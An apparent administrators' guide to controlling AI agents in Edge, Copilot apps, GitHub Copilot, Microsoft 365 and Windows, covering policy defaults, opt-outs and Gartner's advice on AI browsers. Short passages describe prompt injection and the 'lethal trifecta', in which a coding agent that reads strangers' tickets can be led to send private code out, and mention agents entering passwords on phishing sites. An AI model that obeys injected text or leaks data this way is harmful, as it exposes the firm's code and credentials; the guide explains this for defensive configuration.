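Microsoft's agent for its Edge browser is called "browsing with Copilot". The user selects it from a menu in the Copilot panel and describes a task, and Copilot works through websites to complete it. As of May 2026, the AllowBrowsingWithCopilot policy controls the agent in Edge 148 and later on Windows and Mac computers.

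| State of the policy | What users start with | Can they change it? | If Microsoft later changes the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabled | On | No | Should stay on |
| Disabled | Off | No | Should stay off |
| Not configured | Off | Yes | Follows the new default |

The agent is initially off whether an organisation disables the policy or leaves it unconfigured. But if the policy is unconfigured, employees can turn the agent on without asking anyone. Microsoft can also change what the unconfigured state means, as it is about to do in its Copilot desktop app.

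Administrators who choose "Disabled" prevent staff from turning the agent on only if they make the policy mandatory. Edge also accepts the policy as a recommended setting, which users can override. In Windows, the folder for recommended settings is labelled "users can override".

A second policy, BrowsingWithCopilotAllowList, lists the only sites Copilot can browse. If the list is empty, the agent cannot work at all. A firm that has configured neither policy is therefore safer than it appears from the table, because an employee could turn the agent on but could not use it on any site.

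An administrator can remove this protection by accident. Suppose they enable AllowBrowsingWithCopilot for 20 testers but apply the list of permitted sites to the whole company. For everyone else, AllowBrowsingWithCopilot is still unconfigured and the list is no longer empty, so any of them with the right licence could turn the agent on. Disabling the agent for everyone outside the test group prevents this.

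Microsoft's setup guide, *Configure browsing with Copilot*, differs from the policy's documentation on whether staff can turn on the agent while AllowBrowsingWithCopilot is unconfigured. According to the guide, the option appears only if the policy is enabled, which would mean that they cannot. Both documents describe the same effect when the policy is disabled, which is another reason to choose that setting.

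Administrators can tick a box that adds Microsoft's selection of sites commonly used for work to the permitted list, but they should read that selection first. They can also add a list of blocked sites, which takes precedence over the permitted list, so a firm could permit its main web address but block the part that holds payroll. On permitted sites, Copilot asks the user to take part when a step involves signing in, saving or submitting. This covers more office work than Google's examples of purchases and emails, because most changes to a business record end with saving or submitting.

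In May the feature was still a preview. Firms had to apply to join, customers in the European Economic Area could not take part, and each user needed a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, so many firms could not have had the agent by accident. Administrators should check the policy again when the preview ends.

### In-app browsing in the Copilot desktop app

Microsoft's new Copilot desktop app for Windows and Mac is separate from Edge and has its own policies. The app can open links that Copilot provides in a pane beside the conversation. For work accounts, these links have so far opened in the computer's default browser unless an administrator enabled the BrowsingEnabled policy.

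Topedia Blog's *In-app browsing in the new Copilot desktop app will be enabled* (2026) reports that, from 3 January 2027, the pane will be on for everyone whose administrator has not disabled it. The policy setting "Not configured" has the same effect as "Disabled" until that date and the same effect as "Enabled" afterwards. Microsoft expects to finish the change during January, so a firm that wants to keep the pane off has about four weeks to set the policy to "Disabled".

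An administrator who disables BrowsingEnabled turns off only Copilot's in-app browsing pane, which opens links but does not act on pages. Cowork, Microsoft's agent for carrying out tasks in Copilot, can still visit websites when a task requires it.

Another policy, EdgeEntraCopilotPageContext, controls whether Copilot in the pane can read page contents, browsing history and video transcripts. If the policy isn't configured, access is on by default outside the EU and off inside it, and users can change the setting themselves. A firm outside the EU that accepts the pane but doesn't want Copilot to read pages has to disable this policy.

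A firm's existing rules for Edge may not help, because the app keeps its own Edge profile, separate from the browser's. Administrators who want to restrict which sites the pane can open should use the app's own lists of blocked and permitted addresses.

### Separate agentic browsers, and Firefox

OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are browsers built around an agent. An employee normally has to install them, so a firm controls their use mainly by limiting which programs staff can install.

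The vendor's own settings give organisations less control. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, customers on its Enterprise plan could use it only if an administrator enabled it, while those on the smaller Business plan had it straight away. But OpenAI also offered Atlas to people with free personal accounts, so leaving the setting off would not have stopped an Enterprise customer's employees from installing Atlas and signing in with a personal account.

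Comet accepts policies from administrators too. A copy of Perplexity's help centre, hosted at an address that is not the company's own, lists many of them, including one that sets which other browser opens certain links. Chrome has the same policy because both browsers are built on the open-source Chromium. Such general policies were written for browsers operated by a person, so an administrator should confirm with Perplexity which policies control the agent before approving Comet. This matters more for Comet than for most products because users have little opportunity to intervene once a task has begun.

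In February 2026, Mozilla added an AI settings page to Firefox 148, with a single switch that blocks the browser's current and future generative AI features. At that point these features were translation, image descriptions in PDF files, tab grouping, link previews and a sidebar for chatbots from other companies. None of them acted on web pages. Users control the switch, but administrators can use Mozilla's GenerativeAI policy to turn such features off and lock that choice.

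Blocking future features in advance is useful because most of the problems in this section come from features that administrators did not know had been added. Chrome's GenAiDefaultSettings policy does something similar for the features it covers. With Microsoft's policies, an administrator has to learn of each new feature and block it separately.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

*Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, a Gartner note from December 2025, gives the best-known advice on agentic browsers. Analyst Dennis Xu, who co-wrote the note, explained the reasoning in Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, published before a Gartner conference in March 2026. Some of Xu's four main concerns are stronger than others.

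- **Data leaves the company.** The AI in these browsers runs on the vendor's servers, so anything an employee has open could go there, sometimes without their knowledge. Any AI service in the cloud carries this risk, but a browser makes it worse because staff keep confidential systems open in other tabs.
- **The agent makes mistakes or visits a fake site.** It may fill in a form wrongly, book the wrong flight or enter a company password on a phishing page. Employees may also have it complete their compulsory security training. Restricting which tasks and sites staff may use it for would deal with much of this, so it is a weaker reason for a complete block.
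- **Vendors choose defaults for convenience.** Many AI browsers keep usage data unless someone changes the setting. This is a strong objection where a firm has no central control and must rely on each user to change settings by hand.
- **New software has undiscovered flaws.** Researchers found a critical vulnerability in Atlas days after its launch. All browsers have had serious flaws, though, and one early case cannot show that Atlas is worse than the rest.

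Xu advised blocking these browsers now and piloting them once they become more secure and reliable. The article also gives guidance for firms that go ahead anyway. They should first review the security of the service behind the browser. Pilot users should understand AI well, give the agent only low-risk tasks without sensitive data, and stop it if it behaves strangely. The firm should turn off data retention, have users delete stored histories regularly, and decide deliberately whether the browser may connect to company email.

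Xu also recommended that firms experiment only with tools they already trust, where possible. Xu gave the example of Edge, which could appeal to firms that already keep sensitive data in Microsoft 365 if Microsoft gave it more agentic functions. Microsoft has since added them. Gartner's advice therefore supports blocking Atlas and Comet more clearly than it supports blocking an agent in Edge that the firm can restrict to named sites.

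Since December 2025, leading models have also become better at resisting prompt injections, and firms can now centrally control the agents in Chrome and Edge. Both changes weaken the case for blocking every agent in every browser. They weaken it less for a separate browser whose maker publishes no safety results for it, as was true of Comet at the end of 2025.

Critics of bans say staff will use the tools anyway, where the firm cannot see them. Google's Still and Berschadski warn that agents outside a firm's control create "'Shadow AI' hotspots" that put sensitive data at risk. Google benefits from this warning because it sells software for finding such tools, but the concern is plausible, since an employee who finds an agent useful and has no approved version can install one on a home computer.

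The objection that a ban moves use to personal devices applies less to browser agents than to chatbots. Anyone can paste a paragraph into a chatbot on a private phone, but an agent is useful for office work only if it can sign in to the firm's systems. A firm that accepts sign-ins only from computers it manages can keep an agent on a home computer out of those systems. Without that restriction, the objection is strong, because banning Atlas from work laptops may move its use to machines where the firm has no logs or policies. The firm should therefore restrict sign-ins before it relies on the ban.

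### Block, pilot or permit certain sites

**Blocking** suits firms that cannot tolerate a single harmful action by an agent, or that have nobody to run a trial. A medical practice or small law firm may gain little from an agent that fills in web forms, and a leak could breach its duty of confidentiality. Blocking is also the easiest choice to maintain, because the firm doesn't have to keep reviewing lists of sites. However, the firm loses whatever time the agent would have saved, and its staff don't learn how well the agent works.

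**A limited pilot** suits a firm with a specific task in mind, such as copying orders from a supplier's website into its own records. The firm learns how often the agent gets that task wrong, which no vendor's test can measure. But a pilot cannot show that the agent is safe. If an attack succeeds once in 10,000 tasks, 20 people who each give the agent five tasks a day for a month will probably not see one succeed.

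**Permitting only certain sites** limits what the agent can read and where it can act, however many people use it. It works best with sites that outsiders cannot write to, such as a firm's internal handbook. Webmail is a bad candidate because strangers can send messages to it. Shared documents, customer reviews and support tickets have the same weakness, even when the site that hosts them is reputable. A permitted list of well-known office services could therefore leave the agent exposed to most of the hostile text it would ever encounter.

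A firm can combine all three by blocking the agent for most staff and piloting it on a few sites:

1. Disable the agent for the whole firm with a mandatory policy, and block the installation of separate agentic browsers.
2. Create a small group of users and enable the agent for that group only.
3. Permit the few sites that the task needs, and apply the list to the same group.
4. Block any part of those sites that handles payments, payroll or user permissions.
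5. Set an end date, after which the agent goes off unless someone decides to keep it.

For most firms, this combination is a better starting point than a permanent ban or the vendor's defaults. The firm should use Chrome or Edge, whichever it already manages, because a separate agentic browser would add another vendor and another set of policies to learn. A firm without a particular task for the agent can stop after the first step.

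## Agents in developer tools: the GitHub Copilot settings

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, stores businesses' code and records who changed it. During 2026, it changed the default for Copilot policies that companies leave unconfigured. Until that summer, GitHub generally kept a Copilot feature or model off if no administrator had configured it. By late October, most were on by default. Microsoft is about to make a similar change in its Copilot desktop app.

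### Copilot's agents and where to control them

A company on GitHub can have one enterprise account with several organisation accounts inside it, often one per division. Each organisation account holds repositories, which store the code for individual projects. The owner of the enterprise account can set a Copilot policy for everyone or let the owners of the organisation accounts decide. Organisation owners cannot override a policy set by the enterprise owner.

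Copilot answers programmers' questions and suggests code, but it also includes several agents and the connectors they use.

| Part | What it does | Which policy controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent mode | Edits files and runs commands from a programmer's code editor | Its own policy, separate from the one for chat in the editor |
| Cloud agent | Works on GitHub's servers and proposes changes to the code | Its own policy, plus a block on repositories |
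| Code review | Comments on proposed changes | Its own policy, plus a block on repositories |
| Copilot CLI | Works from the command line, where programmers type instructions to the computer | Its own policy |
| MCP servers | Connect agents to outside tools and data sources | One policy for all such connectors in Copilot |
| Claude and Codex agents | Do similar work to the cloud agent, using Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents | Separate policies for these agents |

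GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* warns that disabling the cloud agent does not disable Claude or Codex. Separate settings can also help, because a company can turn off agent mode and still let programmers chat with Copilot in their editors.

### How GitHub moved from opt-in to opt-out

Agent mode was already on for all users when GitHub gave administrators a policy to control it in November 2025. GitHub set the policy to Enabled by default to avoid disrupting those users, so a company that had never approved agent mode had to find the new setting and turn it off.

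GitHub handled unconfigured policies more cautiously at the time. An error had occasionally let organisation accounts turn on features that the enterprise account had left unconfigured. GitHub fixed this in the same month, so that an organisation's policy defaulted to Disabled when the enterprise had not configured it. The fix left on any features that organisations had already enabled through the error, so some companies may have kept running features for which the enterprise had set no policy. In May 2026, GitHub still described "Unconfigured" as a placeholder that it treated as disabled until someone chose an option.

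GitHub changed the default for AI models first. Its July notice gave administrators 28 days to object before the new default began to apply on 26 August. GitHub then applied it to companies at different times up to 1 September, according to its *Global model policy generally available*. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) reports that this change turned on Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for customers who had not changed their settings.

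Some models stay off until an administrator enables them. GitHub lists three kinds: models still in preview, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and models that its data retention agreement does not cover. For example, when GitHub added Claude Fable 5.2 to Copilot in November, it left the model off by default for company customers because the model requires data retention (GitHub, 2026).

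GitHub extended the approach to features on 24 September, when it announced a "Default policy for new features" that would take effect on 22 October. Digital Matters describes three options. "Enabled", the default, turns on current and future features that nobody has configured. "Disabled" keeps current unconfigured features off, and future ones off until an administrator approves them. "Let organizations decide" leaves the choice to the owners of the organisation accounts.

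The policy covers the released features on GitHub's "Features & clients" page, as well as code review and MCP servers. The Copilot CLI appears on that page, so it is probably included. Preview features remain opt-in, and an administrator's choice about a preview carries over to the full release. An unconfigured preview will turn on when GitHub fully releases it, unless the company has changed the default. Before 22 October, GitHub showed administrators a banner with the number of eligible policies they had not configured, which was the quickest way to see how much would change.

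GitHub went ahead with the plan. Its list of October updates (GitHub, 2026) includes "Global default for Copilot features generally available", dated 22 October, but does not show when the change reached each customer. Makhana Mornings' *GitHub Copilot’s defaults need a deliberate decision* (2026) called 22 October the start of a gradual change, and found that GitHub's documentation still described the policy as not currently active that day. The model default took about a week to reach everyone. By early December, more than six weeks had passed since the feature default launched, so an administrator should assume that it applies and check the company's own settings to confirm.

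GitHub's handling of the change has merits. GitHub gave the same notice as it did for models and again preserved explicit choices. Administrators can also use a single setting to refuse both current and future features, which Microsoft's policies for Edge do not allow.

But GitHub also reversed the meaning of a setting that people already relied on. An administrator who read in May that unconfigured policies counted as disabled had good reason to leave them unconfigured, but doing so later allowed the features. GitHub seems to have recognised this problem with its default for models. In August, it was considering a change to make every policy reflect "an explicit, intentional choice rather than an inferred one". A month later, it announced a default for features under which inaction again counts as consent.

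Even a setting that an administrator has checked can change in this way if its value is "Default". In August, GitHub (2026) announced that the default depth of Copilot's code reviews would change from "Lite" to "Balanced" on 28 September. Customers whose setting was "Default" had to select "Lite" explicitly to keep it.

### How three settings came through the change

The table follows a feature covered by the October policy, such as code review, at a company whose administrator configured nothing further after May.

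| Policy in the enterprise account | May 2026 | After the change, if the new default is "Enabled" | After the change, if the new default is "Disabled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly disabled | Off | Off | Off |
| Unconfigured | Off | On | Off |
| Left to each organisation account, whose owner has disabled it | Off | Off | Off |
| Left to each organisation account, whose owner has not configured it | Off | On | Off |

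An explicit refusal has the same result throughout. An unconfigured policy has the opposite result after October unless someone changes the new default.

Leaving the decision to the organisation accounts is risky because the enterprise owner and the organisation's owner can each assume that the other has dealt with it. The organisation's owner may not know that there is a choice to make. If the enterprise owner also selects "Let organizations decide" for the new default, each organisation account follows its own default. Convective recommends telling every organisation's owner about the decision and the date, because otherwise the change will take effect unnoticed in the teams with the least oversight.

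When a programmer holds Copilot licences from several organisation accounts, GitHub applies the least restrictive policy among them for most features. If a bank's payments division disables the cloud agent but its marketing division enables it, a programmer with licences from both can use the agent everywhere, including on payments work. The same rule covers agent mode, code review, the Copilot CLI and MCP servers. GitHub applies the strictest policy for only a few settings, such as access to Copilot usage statistics.

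The bank could prevent this by disabling the agent for the whole enterprise, or by licensing payments programmers only through their own division. If the enterprise account issues the licence directly, the organisation accounts' choices do not apply, and a setting called "Policies for enterprise-assigned users" determines whether a delegated feature is on or off.

An enterprise owner can also choose which organisation accounts may enable the cloud agent, either by name or by a property such as region or compliance level. GitHub checks those properties only once, when the owner configures the policy. If an account later moves to a stricter compliance level, the agent stays available there until someone changes the policy by hand.

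### MCP servers need a separate decision

MCP servers could add more risk than any other part of the October change. An MCP server is a connector, built to the Model Context Protocol standard, that gives an agent access to an outside tool or data source. Convective says it would never leave the policy on MCP servers to a default.

The danger is the combination that Willison calls the lethal trifecta. A coding agent has access to private code. If a programmer connects it to a customer support ticket system, it also reads text from strangers. If the same connector can post replies, the agent can send the code out.

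Enabling the MCP policy connects nothing until a programmer adds a server. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* points out that, without further restrictions, any programmer can do this from their own configuration file. The October default therefore lets individual programmers decide which outside services an agent can reach.

A company that has no use for these connectors should disable the policy. One that needs a few has two main ways to limit them:

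- It can publish a list of approved MCP servers. The list applies in code editors and the Copilot CLI, but the cloud agent ignores it and uses servers configured for a repository or for a custom version of the agent.
- It can use a control that GitHub added in November, called `strictPluginOnlyCustomization`, which blocks servers that programmers or projects add on their own. Servers can then come only from plugins, which are installable packages, or from settings that the company manages.

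The November control is off unless an administrator turns it on. It also doesn't restrict where plugins come from, so a programmer could still install one from an unfamiliar source. A second setting, `strictKnownMarketplaces`, limits the sources. KBY Technologies recommends restricting MCP servers and executable extensions first and leaving less risky additions open initially. This is sensible because a company that blocks everything at once may break tools its programmers depend on.

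### What a company loses by refusing

In the same August notice, GitHub said it would merge the cloud agent with Copilot's chat on github.com and in its mobile app. One policy would replace the separate ones, and the merged product would be on by default. Companies could previously offer their staff chat on the website without the cloud agent, but a company that opts out after the merger loses Copilot on both the website and the app.

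Copilot in code editors has its own policies, so a company that refuses the merged product can still keep chat in the editor and disable agent mode there. Programmers who mostly work in an editor may hardly notice the difference, but managers and others who use Copilot only on the website would lose it completely.

GitHub gave 28 September as the earliest date for the merger but did not promise a fixed date, so administrators should check whether it has reached their account. Before the launch, the policy appeared in Copilot's settings as "Copilot cloud agent (coming soon)".

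Companies that accept the merged product also accept longer data retention. GitHub said it would keep their chat data for the life of the account instead of 28 days, as it already did for the cloud agent. Programmers paste customer records and passwords into chats while debugging, and these could then be kept for years. For a company with strict rules on deleting customer data, this may be a stronger reason to refuse the product than anything the agent does.

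GitHub leaves Claude Fable 5.2 off because the model requires data retention, yet it planned to turn on a version of Copilot that keeps chats for as long as the account exists. This is probably because GitHub treats storage by an outside model provider as a new risk, whereas it already holds its customers' code. That difference matters to a company choosing its suppliers, but not to one that has promised to delete the data.

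Refusing new models by default creates maintenance work. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* reports that GitHub is retiring ten Copilot models between 16 November and 18 December 2026. Six of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, go on 14 December. GitHub enables most of the replacements for companies that have kept the model default on, but if a company has turned it off, an administrator has to enable each replacement, or programmers lose the old model without getting the new one.

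KBY Technologies argues that this penalises the companies that reviewed AI most carefully. The objection is fair, but the penalty is small for a company that tracks the retirement dates, because an administrator can enable the replacements before the old models are retired. Some companies that kept the default on must also act, because GitHub's suggested replacement for Claude Fable 5 is Fable 5.2, which stays off until an administrator enables it.

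Keeping the default on can also lead to new charges when models are added. On 17 November, two Microsoft models, MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash, became available to companies that had neither turned off the default nor disabled those models. GitHub bills both by usage.

A company can also refuse Copilot altogether by removing its licences. GitHub gives no partial refund for a licence removed during the month, and a company that cancels completely may face new account checks if it returns. GitHub began including Copilot access in its GitHub Enterprise licences in October 2026, so staff may have access even if their company never bought Copilot separately. Administrators of GitHub Enterprise accounts should therefore check the Copilot policies too.

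### Blocking people and blocking repositories

Most Copilot policies that a company sets apply only to people who get their licence from that company. A freelancer with a personal licence, or a partner firm's employee with a licence from that firm, could use Copilot's cloud agent in the company's repositories even after the company had disabled it for its own staff. GitHub's *Blocking agentic features in your enterprise* describes separate settings that block the cloud agent and Copilot code review in the company's repositories, regardless of who supplied the licence.

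| What the administrator does | Staff in the company's repositories | Staff in other repositories | Outsiders in the company's repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disables the agent for licence holders | Blocked | Blocked | Can still use it |
| Blocks the agent in the company's repositories | Blocked | Can still use it | Blocked |

"Staff" here means people who have only a company licence. An employee who also pays for a personal licence can use the agent as any outsider can. A company that wants to keep the agent away from both its people and its code needs both measures.

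To disable agents for licence holders, an enterprise owner follows these steps, based on GitHub's instructions:

1. Click the profile picture at the top right of GitHub and open the enterprise account.
2. Click "AI controls" at the top of the page.
3. In the sidebar, choose "Agents" for the cloud agent, code review, Claude and Codex, "Copilot" for other Copilot features, or "MCP" for MCP servers.
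4. Open each policy and set it to disabled, even if it already appears to be off.

The fourth step matters because an unconfigured policy may appear to block a feature without actually blocking it. The owner should also set "Default policy for new features" to "Disabled", so that later features stay off until they are approved. Models have a separate policy, "Default availability for released models".

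To block the agents in repositories, an enterprise owner or someone with GitHub's "AI manager" role follows these steps:

1. Open the enterprise account, click "AI controls" and then "Agents".
2. Under "Available agents", click "Copilot Cloud Agent" and turn on the setting that blocks it in all repositories the enterprise owns.
3. Go back to "Available agents", click "Copilot code review" and turn on the setting that blocks it in all enterprise repositories.

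By default, anyone with a paid Copilot licence can request a code review in any repository they can access, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). Since October, administrators who want code review for company staff but not for outsiders have been able to restrict requests to people whose licence comes from the company. If the owner of an organisation account turns this restriction on, the people who run individual repositories cannot turn it off.

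The repository blocks cover only the cloud agent and code review. If a freelancer copies a company's code to a laptop and opens it in an editor with a personal Copilot licence, the company's agent mode policy does not apply because the licence is personal, and the repository block does not apply to the local copy. To prevent this, the company would have to provide the freelancer's computer or limit who can copy the code.

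### Other coding tools

GitHub's settings do not control every agent on a programmer's computer. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, can run agents that, according to GitHub's documentation, "are not managed through GitHub at all". It can also continue sessions that a programmer started with a Claude agent in another application. To keep all agents out of Visual Studio Code, an administrator therefore has to use the editor's own settings as well as GitHub's agent mode policy.

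In a preview that began in November, some customers' staff can also use the Copilot CLI without a GitHub account, by signing in with their Microsoft work account and a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. KBY Technologies notes that Microsoft 365's settings then govern which models they can use. This option is limited to companies in Microsoft's Frontier preview programme that pay for Copilot by usage. Those companies would need to check both GitHub's and Microsoft 365's settings to confirm that the Copilot CLI is off.

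Copilot is a plugin in JetBrains' code editors, so removing the plugin removes Copilot. Companies that keep it can control it centrally. In August, GitHub (2026) extended its enterprise controls in these editors to plugins, MCP servers and the agent's permission modes, which determine when it must ask before acting. GitHub's policies do not cover JetBrains' own AI tools, so a company that has disabled Copilot still needs to check JetBrains' settings.

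Cursor is a code editor built around AI, so keeping the editor without the agent is a less natural choice. A company that wants to do this can ask the vendor whether an administrator can turn the agent off for everyone. If not, the surest way to avoid the agent is to stop staff from installing Cursor, as with the separate agentic browsers.

GitHub's MCP policy for Copilot does not control even GitHub's own MCP server when a programmer uses it inside Cursor, although that server can give Cursor's agent access to the company's repositories. A company that permits Cursor has to restrict that connection separately, and a company that bans Cursor has to enforce the ban on the computers its programmers use.

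## Agents in Windows, office suites and business applications

Opt-outs vary widely across Windows, office suites and business applications. On company computers, an administrator can remove one AI feature from Windows and delete everything that feature saved. Atlassian, which makes software for tracking projects and sharing documents, told a customer in 2025 that two parts of its AI system were always on.

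Vendors also use the word "agent" loosely. Microsoft applies it to Researcher, which compiles reports from the web and a user's files, and to Analyst, which works through data. Both mostly produce something for a person to read, so they are closer to assistants. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork carries out tasks across several Microsoft 365 services. Cowork is therefore a higher priority than Researcher for firms worried about wrong actions, but those worried about leaks have to consider both, as EchoLeak showed.

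### The main agent switch in Microsoft 365

Administrators control access to most Microsoft 365 agents from the Microsoft 365 admin center, under Agents > Settings > User access. They can choose "All users", "No users" or "Specific users/groups". The default is "All users", so a company that has never changed the setting allows agents for everyone, subject to any limits it has set on apps. "No users" stops people from using agents, which is degree 2 on the five-degree scale. Collab365's *Microsoft centralizes access controls for workplace AI agents* described the same choices in August 2026 and cautioned that the setting controls access but does not prove that an agent is safe.

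An administrator can also allow or block agents according to whether Microsoft, the company itself or an outside publisher made them. Blocking those from outside publishers is a sensible first step for a company that wants to keep some agents, because Microsoft's agreements do not cover data that another company's service processes. If the administrator blocks Microsoft's own agents, staff can no longer install them but can still see them, so an employee may mistakenly report that an agent is on.

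The "No users" setting does not fully block Researcher and Analyst, the two agents that Microsoft has kept available to Copilot licence holders since December 2025. If a company has turned agents off, these two disappear from Copilot Chat's left-hand menu and users can no longer call them up by typing @, but they still work from the chat's tools. "No users" therefore provides only degree 1 for them. To reach degree 2, an administrator has to block each one in the agent inventory, the admin center's list of agents. Microsoft left existing blocks in place.

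Microsoft described Researcher and Analyst as part of the "core default experience" and said it was responding to customer feedback. Some customers had probably turned agents off to stop staff from installing unfamiliar ones, and had lost features they were paying for. A separate switch for these two agents would have solved that problem without overriding the choice of companies that wanted no agents at all.

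Organisations also need to decide separately about the agents built into Teams, including Facilitator, which works in meetings, and Channel Agent, which works in a team's shared channels. Both are on by default for licensed users, according to Collab365's *Teams admin center gets its own page for built-in AI agents*. Since July 2026, administrators have controlled them in the Teams admin center, under Teams apps > Built-in Teams agents, where they can make each agent available to everyone, some people or no one. The page lists only the agents Microsoft has already released to the organisation, so someone has to check it again when new ones arrive.

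Some blocks apply in only one application. SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared documents, has agents that answer questions about the files on a site. In autumn 2025, Microsoft gave administrators a way to block individual SharePoint agents, but the block applied only in Copilot Chat. Staff could still use a blocked agent in SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams, according to Microsoft's *Manage SharePoint agents in Copilot Control System*. This control therefore rates as degree 2 in Copilot Chat, with no opt-out in the other three applications.

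In July 2026, Microsoft made its Microsoft 365 Admin agent available to everyone who holds a standard administrator role (Microsoft, 2026). Administrators can describe a change in ordinary language, and the agent makes it once they approve. The agent has only the permissions of the person using it, but an administrator's permissions can be among the widest in a company. A firm that reviews only the agents its ordinary staff can use would miss this one. The admin center has settings to restrict it.

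### Removing Copilot Chat

Copilot Chat, an AI assistant, is included at no extra cost with most Microsoft 365 business licences. It is harder to remove than many agents because it appears in so many places.

The most obvious setting, "Do not pin Copilot Chat in Microsoft 365 apps", reaches only degree 1. It removes the chat from the menus in Outlook and Teams, but staff can still open it at its web address. Since 28 January 2026, the setting has had no effect in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, where the chat always appears in the menu. Microsoft says that turning off another setting, "Let users access Microsoft apps in your tenant", does not turn Copilot off, although the name sounds broad enough to cover it.

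To reach degree 2, an administrator must block the app named Copilot under Integrated Apps in the admin center. This stops the chat in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, Outlook and Teams, and on the web. The block also applies to people with a paid Copilot licence, unless the administrator limits it to certain groups. Blocking the chat in the Edge browser requires a separate policy.

Microsoft does not support blocking Copilot's web addresses on a company network and warns that doing so may break the applications that contain Copilot.

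### Copilot Cowork, which is off by default

Cowork takes on long tasks and returns a finished result. One team used it to compare nearly 4,000 files from two versions of a product, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026). Microsoft kept Cowork off by default at its full release on 16 June 2026. Users need a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, and their organisation must agree to pay for Cowork by usage, so whoever sets up that billing also decides who gets access.

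Microsoft made Cowork, its more powerful agent, opt-in but left Researcher on even where companies had turned agents off. Price probably explains this better than risk. Researcher is included in the licence, whereas every Cowork task adds to the bill, and Microsoft presented the "off" default as one of its cost controls. Vendors do not always leave usage-billed features off, though. GitHub turned on two usage-billed Copilot models by default in November.

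ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026) reports that Microsoft will make Cowork visible to all Copilot licence holders from the end of January 2027, or a month later for companies on a deferred schedule. It will do the same for Copilot Code, which builds software, and Autopilot, an agent that keeps working when its user is away. Making the agents visible does not turn them on. If a company has not enabled billing, staff who see Cowork can request access, and an administrator must approve or refuse. Microsoft expects the administrator to weigh policy, cost and compliance. A company that has decided against these agents should configure how it handles such requests before the end of January, or its administrators may have to refuse them one at a time.

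Companies that enable Cowork can still limit what it does:

- **Actions.** During the preview, Cowork had to get the user's explicit approval before acting, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*. Administrators can go further with a policy named CopilotCoworkToolActionsEnabled. If they disable it, Cowork cannot act on the user's behalf in the Copilot app. If nobody configures it, each user decides. Microsoft (2026) lists the policy only for Windows, so it may not cover someone who opens Cowork on a Mac or in a browser.
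- **Web browsing.** Cowork can do tasks on websites through Edge, with the user's existing logins. This ability was off by default in June, as Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork generally available today* explains, and has its own company-wide setting, "Cowork Browsing". Cowork also follows the lists of permitted and blocked sites that a company has set for Edge.

The distinction between assistant and agent is also about to become less clear. In September, Microsoft announced that Copilot would soon choose between Chat, Cowork and Code for each request, so users would no longer have to. After this change, described in the repost *Microsoft Introducing new Unified Copilot Desktop App with Home, Code, and Autopilot*, an employee who thinks they are asking a question could start an agent. A company that wants to keep staff away from Cowork will then need a policy, because telling them to use only Chat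 will not work.

Microsoft also lets companies choose whose AI models Copilot may use. From 9 December 2026, it will turn on Anthropic's Claude models for customers in the UK and most of Europe who have made no choice. ChangePilot points out that Microsoft is also retiring the option to allow Claude only for Copilot in Microsoft 365 apps, and is moving companies that chose it to "All users", the broadest setting. Companies that chose "No users" will keep that setting, but it does not turn off Cowork, which can also run on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

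### The Copilot app that installs itself

The Microsoft 365 Copilot app combines chat and agents. Microsoft installs it in the background on Windows computers that have the desktop Office programs, unless an administrator opts out. Microsoft (2025) first announced this in September 2025. Neowin reported in *Microsoft resumes forced Copilot app installation on some Windows PCs* that Microsoft stopped the installations in March 2026 because of a technical fault and resumed them in mid-June. An administrator who saw no new app in April could easily have concluded that there was nothing to opt out of.

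Companies in the European Economic Area do not get the automatic installation. Neither do computers on the Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel, the slowest of Microsoft's update schedules for Office. Everyone else can refuse it as follows, based on instructions from Microsoft:

1. Sign in to the Microsoft 365 Apps admin center. This is a different site from the Microsoft 365 admin center, which has no such checkbox.
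2. Choose Customization > Device Configuration, then open the "Modern Apps settings" tab.
3. Select "Microsoft 365 Copilot app" and clear the box for automatic installation.
4. Click Save.

This keeps the program off the computer (degree 4), but staff can still use the web version and Copilot inside Word or Excel. An administrator can turn off Copilot in those apps by disabling the Office "connected experiences" (cloud features) that analyse document content. That setting does not stop the Copilot app from being installed (Windows Latest, 2026), so a company that wants neither the app nor Copilot in Office has to change both settings.

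### Removing the other Copilot app from Windows

Windows computers may also have an app called Microsoft Copilot, which is for personal accounts. Microsoft sends anyone who tries to sign in with a work account to the business version on the web, but an employee could still sign in with a personal account and paste company data into the app.

In April 2026, Microsoft gave administrators a policy, RemoveMicrosoftCopilotApp, that uninstalls this app. According to Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026), it works only if the computer also has the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, the user did not install the personal app themselves, and nobody has opened it in the previous 28 days. Petri's *New Windows 11 Policy to Let Admins Remove Microsoft Copilot Automatically* calls the 28-day rule tough to meet. An employee who opens the app every two weeks, even by accident, keeps it indefinitely. The policy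 is degree 4, but the removal may not last because it happens only once and users can reinstall the app.

AppLocker, a Windows tool that controls which programs people can run, can be set to prevent the personal Copilot app from being installed and stop any existing copy from opening. Microsoft recommends it over an older policy, "Turn Off Windows Copilot", which it plans to retire. Companies that still rely on the older policy should replace it.

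### Agents in Windows itself

Windows also has a setting called "Experimental agentic features" that creates a separate account and desktop for an agent. The agent can then click, type and scroll in other programs while the user does something else. Copilot Actions, a Microsoft agent in preview, works this way.

The setting is off by default, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). Only someone with administrator rights on the computer can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses that computer. In large companies, this is usually the IT department, but staff at small companies often have administrator rights on their own laptops and can turn it on themselves.

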